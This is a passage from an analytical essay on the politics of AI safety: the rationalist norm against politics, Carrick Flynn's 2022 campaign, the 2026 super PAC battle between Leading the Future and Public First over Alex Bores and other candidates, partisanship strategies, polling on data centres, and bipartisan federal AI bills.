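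If he is right, political inexperience did no harm, because skilled lobbyists would only have brought about a government programme sooner. The Singularity Institute once kept quiet out of a similar worry, that it would start a race. This worry is a better defence of the abstention rule than anything in Yudkowsky's essay.

The history is less one-sided than Landau-Taylor suggests. The United States built nuclear weapons, but it also regulated civilian nuclear power heavily enough to slow it down, and Grace's example of human cloning has no military programme behind it. Landau-Taylor shows that rationalists helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started, but not that other investors would have stayed out of the field without them. LessWrong readers also objected that most people who want to buy time want it for alignment research. Technical knowledge accumulates even while institutions decay, although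 one of those readers doubted that a hundred years would be enough to solve alignment.

Landau-Taylor's prediction has not yet had a proper test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with published plans and incident reports, and a legislator could vote for either without believing that superintelligence is possible. His criticism applies much more to ControlAI, which tells politicians directly that superintelligent systems could end human life. The British MPs who acted on that message asked for the power to switch AI systems off, but they were backbenchers, and Landau-Taylor was writing about governments with budgets and armies, which backbenchers don't control.

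## AI-safety money and candidates in elections

While the lobbyists behind SB 1047 and the Center for AI Policy tried to persuade sitting politicians, others who worry about AI have tried to influence who gets elected. Their first large attempt was in 2022, and by 2026 they were helping to fund one of the most expensive campaigns of the midterms.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

In May 2022 Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a US House seat in Oregon. He had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and co-written the 2016 Oxford paper on policy for superintelligence, but he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, funded the super PAC Protect Our Future, which spent about $10 million on the race. Flynn came second of nine candidates, with about half as many votes as the winner, Andrea Salinas.

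*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, which appeared on the EA Forum just after the vote, blames the loss mostly on poor preparation. Flynn had few local allies, had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections. He was not used to talking like a politician and made damaging misstatements. Rivals and a local news outlet portrayed him as the cryptocurrency industry's candidate. Bankman-Fried also backed more experienced candidates in other states, and the same attack did them little harm. According to the post, Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first.

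A local Democratic organiser disagreed in the comments. The organiser thought that Flynn had a chance only because so many candidates split the vote, and that he would have lost by more in a smaller field. Voters had seen as many as three of his advertisements in an hour of television and still didn't know what he had done. People asked the organiser about the claim on Flynn's website that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, wanting to know how he had done it and with whom. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had more than 750 contributions from the state. Another commenter said they had found most of the post's lessons in ten minutes of searching for advice on how to run for Congress.

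The race also produced an example of the bias that Yudkowsky warned about. Shortly before the vote, a prediction market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each, and some effective altruists wrongly inferred that the race would be close and that small donations could decide it. If every result from a 20-point loss to a 20-point win for Flynn were equally likely, each candidate would have a 50% chance, but the chance of a result within one point either way would be only 2 in 40, or 5%. The post's author thought most people making this argument would have seen the mistake in another context, and put it down to something like tribalism. He did not think it had led to any terrible decisions, and he had given the legal maximum himself.

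Protect Our Future also attacked Salinas. According to the organiser, it described a drug company's $250 contribution in 2018 as financing her campaign. Salinas won the seat, so people who cared about pandemics had helped pay for attacks on a future member of Congress whose vote they might need.

### Who runs the two networks

Leading the Future, the network that wants light federal rules in place of state laws, has little to do with the rationalists. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run it, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together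 gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The network's closest connection to the rationalists is Brockman's old LessWrong reading group.

Public First, which wants stricter rules, is harder to classify. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Neither came from the rationalist community, but some of the donors did, or work with people who did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and several researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave six-figure sums. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* links some of the individual donors to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI-safety community.

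Most of the money has no publicly named source because Public First Action, the nonprofit at the head of the network, does not have to disclose its donors. The network's three super PACs had raised roughly $30 million by the end of September, excluding transfers between them, and about $24 million of that came from the nonprofit. These figures come from filings compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its page on the network's Republican arm, *Defending Our Values PAC*.

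Even Anthropic's share is unclear. The nonprofit announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), an Axios report, cites a source who said Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. In September Scripps News also put the total at $80 million but attributed half of it to Anthropic. A second $20 million from Anthropic should have raised the total to about $100 million, unless the June figure already included promised money. Anthropic gave its first donation on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections, but the donation could still pay for issue advertisements and free other money for candidates.

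Public First is therefore a campaign run by professional politicians, with money from an AI company and from people worried about AI. It shows what the wider AI-safety movement could pay for by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of whether rationalists had become good at politics.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on safety plans and incident reports, announced a run for Congress in Manhattan in the autumn of 2025. The same day, a LessWrong member urged readers to donate, calling it the kind of opportunity that comes up once every couple of years. The member estimated that money given in the first 24 hours would do about 20% more good because a strong start would attract favourable press. When Scott Wiener announced his campaign two days later, the same member rated a donation to him as 75% as good, because he was running for Nancy Pelosi's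 seat and she had not yet said whether she would retire. The member gave Wiener $7,000, the legal maximum, and warned readers who worked on federal policy that backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent could hurt their careers.

These appeals were more careful than the arguments effective altruists had made for Flynn. At least some LessWrong members had also moved far from the abstention rule, since they were asking strangers on the site to donate to election campaigns.

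In November Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was not close to being the front-runner, and Weigel argued in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that the attack had helped him by making him the industry's chief enemy. The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $15 million supporting him, $3 million of it by early June. The rest came in the last weeks before the vote on 23 June, when many voters had probably already made up their minds.

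Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state assembly member. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher had been expected to win and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

Outside money for Bores, who lost, roughly equalled the outside money on the other side, though it might look twice as large. Transformer's tracker lists two smaller groups that had spent another $2.5 million for him by early June, which brings his total to at least $17.5 million. Bloomberg's contribution and Think Big's attacks come to about $18.2 million. These sums leave out what the candidates raised themselves. They suggest that Public First's spending mostly offset money from the other side.

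In *The Flood*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that concentrated spending usually does this. If one network backs one candidate heavily, the other has a reason to attack that candidate and can often do enough damage with less money. He writes that the fight left early donors unhappy and made some politicians reluctant to take any position on AI. He also gives the best reason for spending the money anyway, which is that if Bores had faced the attacks alone and lost, other legislators might have concluded that writing an AI law ends careers. Many had reached the same conclusion about opposing cryptocurrency after Fairshake's campaigns in 2024.

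The victory also cost Leading the Future financial support. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action's organisers attributed part of their own fundraising to anger at the industry's attacks.

### Wiener and Rutinel

Two other candidates who had written state AI laws won seats in Congress in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, took Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, so the change of member matters for AI policy even though the seat was already Democratic.

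Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, made his record on AI central to his campaign and unseated Gabe Evans, a Republican, in Colorado's 8th district. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent nearly $600,000 against Evans. The money helped, but it was a fraction of what the network spent on Bores, and Democrats were winning competitive seats across the country on election night.

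People worried about extinction joined campaigns that experienced politicians had already built, so neither result depended on rationalists learning to run for office. Wiener had been a state senator for almost ten years, and both he and Rutinel had the local record and allies that Flynn lacked. Rutinel's victory also gave the movement a colleague who is interested in regulating AI but doesn't necessarily share its fear of extinction.

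### The totals for November 2026

By NDTV Profit's count, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, or 59%. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, or 85%, with two still undecided, including a close Senate race in Mississippi. If they won both, the total would rise to 43, or 90%.

Published spending figures differ because they cover different things. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's total at at least $54 million. Federal Election Commission filings, which cover super PACs' spending on federal candidates, show much lower figures.

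| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Super PAC spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest single contest | $8.2 million against Bores | $15.0 million for Bores |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The lower figure for Leading the Future fits other reports well. UA.News gives $27.4 million for the primaries and Stan gives about $10 million for the general election, a total of about $37.4 million. The remaining $17 million or so includes more than $2 million for the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, which is not a federal election, and probably issue advertisements and running costs. Public First's gap is larger, at nearly $37 million, and its transfer to Wiener's supporters explains only $3 million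 of it.

Some smaller discrepancies come from counting at different times. Reports just after the election put Leading the Future's spending on the South Carolina senator Darline Graham at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, and later filings put it at $5.2 million. The Bores figures are harder to explain. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts Jobs and Democracy PAC's support for Bores at $13.2 million, $1.8 million less than Transformer's total, although both counts came months after the primary. The two trackers may treat late or corrected filings differently. NDTV Profit and Stan also give about $15 million, so the higher figure is probably right.

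### Why win rates say little about influence

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that groups like Leading the Future had struggled to turn their spending into victories. Leading the Future's network won 85% of its races, but most of its candidates would have won without its support. For example, it spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres, a Democratic incumbent in one of the safest districts in New York.

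A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose that 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning with no help, and the other eight had an even chance. The expected number of winners is

0.97 × 40 + 0.5 × 8 = 42.8

so a network with no influence at all would have done about as well as Leading the Future did. If its money had raised the chances of the eight candidates in close races from 50% to 60%, it would have gained 0.8 of a seat on average. Nobody could detect such an effect in the total, because luck alone easily moves the result by two or three seats. The chances in this example are invented, but any group that mostly backs safe candidates has the same problem.

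Public First's lower rate is just as hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress in a national swing, and most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent about $1.6 million supporting the Republican Scott Singer and opposing one of his rivals. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 in the primaries on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. The result counts as a win for light regulation and a loss for strict regulation, but the swing to Democrats explains it at least as well. The same swing hurt Leading the Future in Montana and North Carolina, where Democrats beat Republicans it had supported with more than $500,000 each.

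Graham's defeat is the most striking case, since Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But Miller and colleagues report that the network spent its money in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger. The industry's support may have hurt her, or the network may have spent the money because she was losing.

Primaries are a better place to look for influence because their turnout is low, and both networks concentrated on them. HR NEWS reports that Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed filings shortly before the election and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. According to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished in mid-2026, 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates had won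 their primaries, with two still to face a vote, as had 10 of Public First's first 11. These records are weak evidence of influence because AI groups usually back incumbents, who rarely lose.

Counting wins and losses also ignores how much was spent on each race. Public First's super PACs spent 57% of their federal-race money on Bores, who lost. White's *Election results* found that tech-industry super PACs as a whole, including cryptocurrency's, achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was on the winning side.

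Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina may be the best evidence that Public First's money changed a result. Public First spent $1.6 million on Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. NDTV Profit describes her victory over a progressive challenger as narrow, while Miller and colleagues describe it as comfortable. In a close race with low turnout, that much advertising could easily have made the difference.

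Even when money decides a primary, the result may reveal little about voters' opinions on AI. One of Leading the Future's advertisements in Texas called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only in connection with defeating China, as Texas Public Radio reported in *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026). Public First similarly ran an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, that quoted Trump's praise for her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

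The networks also want influence over politicians after they take office, and their candidates' victories could overstate or understate that influence. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect whom Leading the Future supported, came out in favour of state AI regulation. A legislator who received no money from the networks might still avoid the subject after watching what happened to Bores. Leading the Future also has an easier task, because it mostly wants to stop bills. A Senate bill normally needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a few dozen friendly senators help a bill's opponents more than its supporters.

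### Whether better preparation would have changed the results

Premise 4 of the argument against the norm is that AI-safety work went worse because its advocates lacked political skill. Flynn's campaign is the strongest electoral evidence for it. His supporters had plenty of money but made mistakes that a local politician would have spotted immediately. The most obvious remedy was for him to hold local office first, which would have taken years. But the organiser who knew the district best did not think he had come close to winning. He also ran mainly on pandemics, months before ChatGPT was released, so his defeat deprived the movement of a possible ally in Congress but did not block any particular AI law.

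Inexperience explains the results of 2026 less well. Former members of Congress ran Public First, and its costliest defeat came against the favourite in a race where another billionaire was spending heavily. It could have put the last $12 million it spent on Bores into other races, but the industry's professionals also made misjudgements. Veterans of the successful cryptocurrency campaign gave an obscure candidate national attention, lost two of their main donors over his defeat, and then spent more than $5 million on a Senate race that their side lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

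Public First's rapid growth also weakens the premise. It matched its rival's spending within about a year of its founding. If a movement can hire experienced campaigners as soon as it has the money, a decade without practice sets it back less than the critics suppose.

Money could not quickly produce experienced candidates. Bores, Wiener and Rutinel each had a record in a state legislature before AI-safety groups got involved, while Flynn, who had no such record, lost despite $10 million in support. A rationalist who had joined a city council in 2012 could have been a credible candidate for Congress by 2022. Nobody knows how many would have tried if the community had had a higher opinion of politics, and election results cannot show this because they include only people who ran.

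## Parties, alliances and whether AI safety becomes partisan

A super PAC can spend money supporting candidates in both parties, but campaigners for AI laws also need lasting allies, and they disagree about where to find them. If AI became polarised, with positions following party lines, regulation would be possible in some years and nearly hopeless in others, and the subject would be exposed to the bias that Yudkowsky described. People worried about AI have proposed four strategies: staying neutral between the parties, allying with the left, courting conservatives, and joining a popular movement that draws on both.

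### Staying bipartisan

The LessWrong post *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but between appearances she argues online about zoning. People would start to doubt that she was really worried. The post argues that leading AI-safety figures make the same mistake when they comment on housing, immigration or the Middle East.

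The author writes that "AI safety is politics" and that a movement which avoided politics would produce papers nobody reads, so the argument is not for the abstention rule. The advice is to do only the politics that AI requires, such as licensing and treaties. That is close to Yudkowsky's example rule, which also objects to politics only where the topic doesn't need it. In practice, organisations would take no position on other subjects and endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI. People in public roles would keep their other opinions to themselves, and the movement would seek champions in both parties. An advocate from the Center for AI Policy had earlier suggested endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, a test that is easier to check.

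*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* cites climate change as a warning, because it became a left-wing cause in the United States despite a universal message about saving the planet. The paper blames fossil-fuel companies that spent decades presenting it that way, remedies that the left already liked, and activists who also took up every other cause. Campaigners control only the last of these. AI regulation also threatens a rich industry, so staying silent on unrelated issues such as zoning might not be enough to keep AI safety from becoming partisan. One commenter also questioned this account of climate politics, because supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split over climate action. Still, campaigners would give up little by avoiding other causes, so doing so would be worthwhile even if it helped only slightly.

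Another post, *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, likewise argues for electing a president "from either party" who is concerned about AI, because such a president could easily slow its development. Leicht would also spend political money on helping presidential hopefuls in both parties find ways to talk about safety.

### Allying with the left

Some replies to the asteroid post rejected neutrality. One commenter wrote that the left had wanted to restrict AI for years and that nothing comparable existed on the right. The commenter thought people worried about AI had been "allergic to the left", so many of them joined AI companies to work on alignment. If they had shared the left's suspicion of commercial motives, the commenter argued, they would have opposed those companies from outside. The commenter also expected extinction to follow an extreme concentration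 of power in a few people's hands. If so, laws against concentrated power would reduce the danger, even when passed by legislators who had never thought about superintelligence.

The post's author answered that much of the left considers AI a scam that does not work. Someone who believes that has little reason to support a treaty on superintelligence. The commenter replied that the left is a big tent and named two left-wing writers who had described AI destroying humanity. A third participant had read the same writers and thought they were mainly worried about cultural decay and had mentioned extinction for effect.

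The alliance has begun in a small way. Transformer reported that Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht criticises what came of such contacts. He considers the bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed unsound and almost certain to fail. He also thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing AI fits its general case against corporations, and that safety advocates only introduced the subject sooner. If so, the advocates would have little influence over what Sanders asks for, and the bill's prospects would depend on how voters feel about democratic socialism.

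### Courting conservatives

The 2024 LessWrong post "Making a conservative case for alignment" proposed presenting AI safety in terms that conservatives already value. There was a practical reason to try, since Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress that year. Supporters point out that the Republican politicians Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis have publicly expressed worries about AI. A reader commenting on Transformer argues that a purely left-wing movement will not influence a right-wing administration, and that Trump's own supporters were crucial in resisting Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land.

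The 2025 National Conservatism Conference showed how much hostility to AI existed on the right. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called for a holy war against AI developers and confronted an executive of the defence-technology company Palantir. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, won applause for saying that he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Miller's remarks are weak evidence that conservatives had turned against AI on their own, because he had taken part in AI-safety discussions for years, but Bannon's remarks and the applause are better evidence.

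LessWrong members argued about whether these people would make reliable allies. Speakers at the conference had complained about unemployment, online censorship of conservatives, sexualised chatbots and insults to Christianity. One critic thought that an AI system that preached conservative values would satisfy many of them without making anyone safer. The critic also feared that much of the movement would follow Trump if he declared AI good. This critic would rather have worked with the Catholic Church, whose views do not depend on one politician. Another doubted that nationalists who want to leave the United Nations would support supervising AI chips jointly with China.

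Others replied that allies need to agree on only one thing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Miller complained that his critics had not read his talk, and asked one of them how many Trump supporters they had spoken to about AI. The critics' doubts matter more for a treaty, which would need the same allies for decades, than for a single vote. Blackburn's help was decisive in the moratorium vote even though her reasons had little to do with extinction.

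### Joining a popular movement

A 2025 poll reported by Transformer found that extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, concludes that safety advocates need to join people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these problems share one cause, a small group of investors and executives whose power nobody can check. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants the safety movement to welcome all of these people and introduce them to that risk later.

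Safety groups have barely tested activism or coalition-building. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the EA Forum, identifies almost no major organisation that had attempted either, and describes PauseAI as the only exception until recently. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

Leicht had already argued against building a popular movement in 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expected it to be "captured by reductive overtones", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and to end up promoting bad proposals. *Seductive Salience* explains how this could happen. Salience is how much voters care about an issue compared with others. Once it is high, politicians attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning on. If unemployment rises for any reason, voters blame AI, and if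 the economy does well they may lose interest, though the danger from advanced systems is the same either way.

Leicht accepts that public anger is useful for stopping things. Musicians, Republican governors and people afraid of extinction could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it. He thinks writing a good safety law takes more precision, so he would keep that work out of public view and use the threat of a populist backlash to make companies compromise. He admits that this postpones the public's say and that it troubles him, but he answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards. In practice, the plan requires both sides to cooperate, and any politician or campaign group that expects to gain from a public fight can start one.

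Data-centre opponents show both the size of the possible coalition and its limits. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up most often, from 28% of respondents, while 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A company could satisfy many of these people by building in another county and paying for its own electricity, while still training the same models.

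### Whether the Biden years lost the Republicans

Some LessWrong members think AI-governance groups have already made the issue partisan. In their view, the groups took technical proposals to whoever was in power, which from 2021 was the Biden administration. Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute. Republicans, who had no strong opinion on these policies before, then came to oppose them. Trump repealed the order, and Vice-President JD Vance criticised AI regulation at a summit in Paris.

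The advocate from the Center for AI Policy agreed that the order had been a mistake. An executive order cannot have sponsors from both parties, and this one did little more than make companies report the results of safety tests. Further laws would have been needed, and going around Congress made legislators less willing to pass them. Another participant defended the order, arguing that Congress seemed unlikely to act and that a company that must report bad results has a reason to improve them.

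However, the advocate thought Republicans could still be persuaded. Republican staff he met in 2025 were willing to consider catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn Trump's position. Later events largely support him. The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 but did not close it, and in June 2026 the White House asked developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by the lawyer Charlie Bullock, describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI. The shift came after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that could carry out cyberattacks of a kind no earlier model could.

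The association with Biden may therefore have set the movement back a year or so without permanently losing it Republican support. Even that estimate may be too high, because Republicans are usually wary of regulating business, whoever proposes it, and a Republican administration might not have welcomed AI rules in 2025 anyway.

### Too little discipline, or American institutions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, traces the problem to a failure of honesty. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that Resolution, an alignment research organisation, withdrew a job offer to him in 2026 because it feared his public political opinions would put off other researchers. He had written a curriculum whose topics included racial differences in IQ, and had posted controversial remarks online. He told Resolution that AI safety would be much better placed if it had taken "a more principled truth-seeking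 stance a decade ago". He thought AI-governance groups would then have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Trump's supporters.

Ngo argues that taboos stop people from noticing what is happening. He believes this is why the populist movements of the past decade surprised almost all intellectuals. People who had discussed right-wing grievances openly might have expected Trump's return and made friends in both parties.

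Critics of the maxim, such as Critch, usually complain that rationalists guarded their reasoning so carefully that they never learned politics. Ngo thinks the opposite of those who did go into politics, that they were not careful enough about their reasoning. Both could be right, since the Washington policy specialists were mostly not the people who had avoided politics on LessWrong.

The asteroid post, which calls silence a virtue, conflicts with Ngo's advice less than it seems to. An organisation can discuss immigration internally to understand Republican voters without its spokespeople posting about it. Ngo was going to be a researcher rather than a spokesperson, so the post's rule about public roles would have restricted him less than Resolution's decision did.

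His historical claim is harder to accept. Biden was president when ChatGPT appeared, and anyone who wanted federal action quickly had to deal with his administration. Clearer thinking might have led advocates to recruit Republicans too, but they would hardly have ignored the White House.

One commenter replied to Ngo that the community's choices made little difference. The commenter expected AI to become partisan by 2028 because American institutions polarise any issue that enough voters care about. The US has only two significant parties and no coalition governments, primaries choose each party's candidates, and voters care more about social questions than economic ones. The commenter advised keeping AI out of the news for as long as possible and passing laws through "Secret Congress", a name for the bipartisan bills that succeed because few people are watching.

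Bans on chemical weapons, which another LessWrong member cited as an issue that had stayed nonpartisan, are not a counterexample, because voters seldom think about them. A better test would be an AI issue that voters do care about, as data centres became in 2026.

### What voters and legislators think

Majorities in both parties want more regulation and do not want a data centre nearby. The first row below comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), and the second comes from the August survey.

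| | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (early 2026) | 77% | 53% | 65% |
| Oppose data centres in their community (August 2026) | 76% | 52% | 65% |

Majorities of both parties take the same side on each question, but the parties differ by 24 points and the Republican majorities are narrow. If about 300 of the August respondents were Republicans, their margin of error would be about six points either way, so that survey alone cannot show that most Republicans are opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides better evidence because its exit poll covered thousands of voters and also found most Republicans against a local data centre. The two surveys in the table asked different questions, so they do not show whether the gap between the parties is growing.

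NBC's exit poll found most voters pessimistic about AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the same poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% would oppose one in their community. CBS's figures are similar but may not be independent, because the research firm SSRS conducted one large poll for several news organisations (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026). The economy and corruption ranked higher than data centres, and people tend to call a topic important when asked about it directly.

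Politicians have divided more clearly than voters. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on their votes and statements, from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They may be close partly because many members have said little about AI, or because each party contains opposing views that cancel out.

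Trump probably explains part of the split over data centres. He told voters that communities without them would end up "backwards and poor", while Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them. An exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power, which has an interest in the result, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The split is less clear outside Congress. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, in which both parties turned against data centres and Republicans were more negative.

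The commenter who blamed institutions was therefore partly right. Data centres are the AI issue that voters have noticed most and the one on which Congress has divided most, for reasons that had little to do with rationalists or effective altruists. But Republican voters have not yet followed Trump, and the parties have not divided in the same way over safety. It is too soon to know whether either will change, because voters often adopt their leaders' positions after an issue has become partisan, and data centres have been a national issue for only about a year.

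### Who sponsors the federal bills

The main federal proposal on AI safety has come from both parties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with support from two more members of each party. In July Obernolte introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept independent audits.

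The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that Obernolte voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election and that Trump has endorsed him several times. He is therefore not a moderate on the edge of his party, and a Republican can evidently propose strict rules for AI companies without losing Trump's support.

The sharpest disagreement is about preemption, which divides both Democrats and safety advocates. The June draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Among safety advocates, Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. Leicht, in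 *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, favours this kind of trade, in which states give up some powers in return for narrow federal safety rules, and wants it done before public attention makes compromise impossible.

Having sponsors from both parties thus has drawbacks, and the groups that bear them may include allies of the safety movement. It is also weak evidence of how Congress would vote, since a handful of sponsors is a small fraction of 535 members. By September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

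### A strong bill with a condition

The strategies lead to different choices when a party wants something in return for its support. Suppose one party's leaders ask AI-safety groups to publicly endorse the party at the next election, and offer in return to pass a law requiring independent audits before companies release their most powerful models. Charities could not legally accept, but other nonprofits and super PACs could.

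| Strategy | If Democrats make the offer | If Republicans make the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay bipartisan | Endorse the bill but not the party, and look for a Republican sponsor | Endorse the bill but not the party, and look for a Democratic sponsor |
| Ally with the left | Accept | Support the bill but refuse the endorsement |
| Court conservatives | Refuse the endorsement, to keep conservative allies | Accept |
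| Join a popular movement | Accept if the bill also helps the movement's other members | Accept on the same terms |

For the next two years, neither party could pass a federal law on its own in return for an endorsement. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Each party would need the other's votes or signature, and an endorsement would make those harder to get. During that time, the advice to stay bipartisan is right about federal law, even for someone who sympathizes entirely with one party. A state where one party holds the governorship and the legislature is different, because its leaders can deliver what they promise.

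If one party wins full control of the federal government in 2028, the choice becomes harder. For example, the party's strong bill might have a 30% chance of passing with the endorsement, while a bipartisan alternative might have a 15% chance of passing and then a 20% chance of being repealed. The alternative would then have a 12% chance of becoming a lasting law, and the partisan bill would do at least as well unless its own chance of repeal was above 60%. These numbers are invented, but Green-Lowe's point that Congress seldom repeals laws is a reason to accept.

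The calculation assumes that the movement will need no further votes after this bill. If audits are only a first step towards a treaty, supporters will later need senators from both parties to ratify it, and senators from the party they campaigned against will remember the endorsement.

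## Proposals for doing politics without losing accuracy

A group that trades endorsements for bills has a reason to overlook its allies' mistakes. The experiments that found only a modest political bias tested people working alone. A political group also chooses its members, rewards loyalty and can drive out critics, so it might reason much worse than those experiments suggest. This possibility is now the best argument for the norm against politics. Some people who accept the argument have still looked for ways to act politically without losing as much accuracy.

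### The prediction that a political community would go insane

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on 5 November 2022, according to LessWrong. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to delay dangerous AI, and wanted 40% to 60% to do so. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka replied that a community spending most of its time on something close to political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". He called his comment a quick rant and warned that he had probably put some points too strongly.

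Habryka thought that people who spend their first years in the field persuading others have little chance to examine the ideas honestly. He also expected campaigners to exaggerate or lie to gain power. People who value honesty would then leave, and those who stayed would use terms such as "alignment" so loosely that they confused themselves as well as the public.

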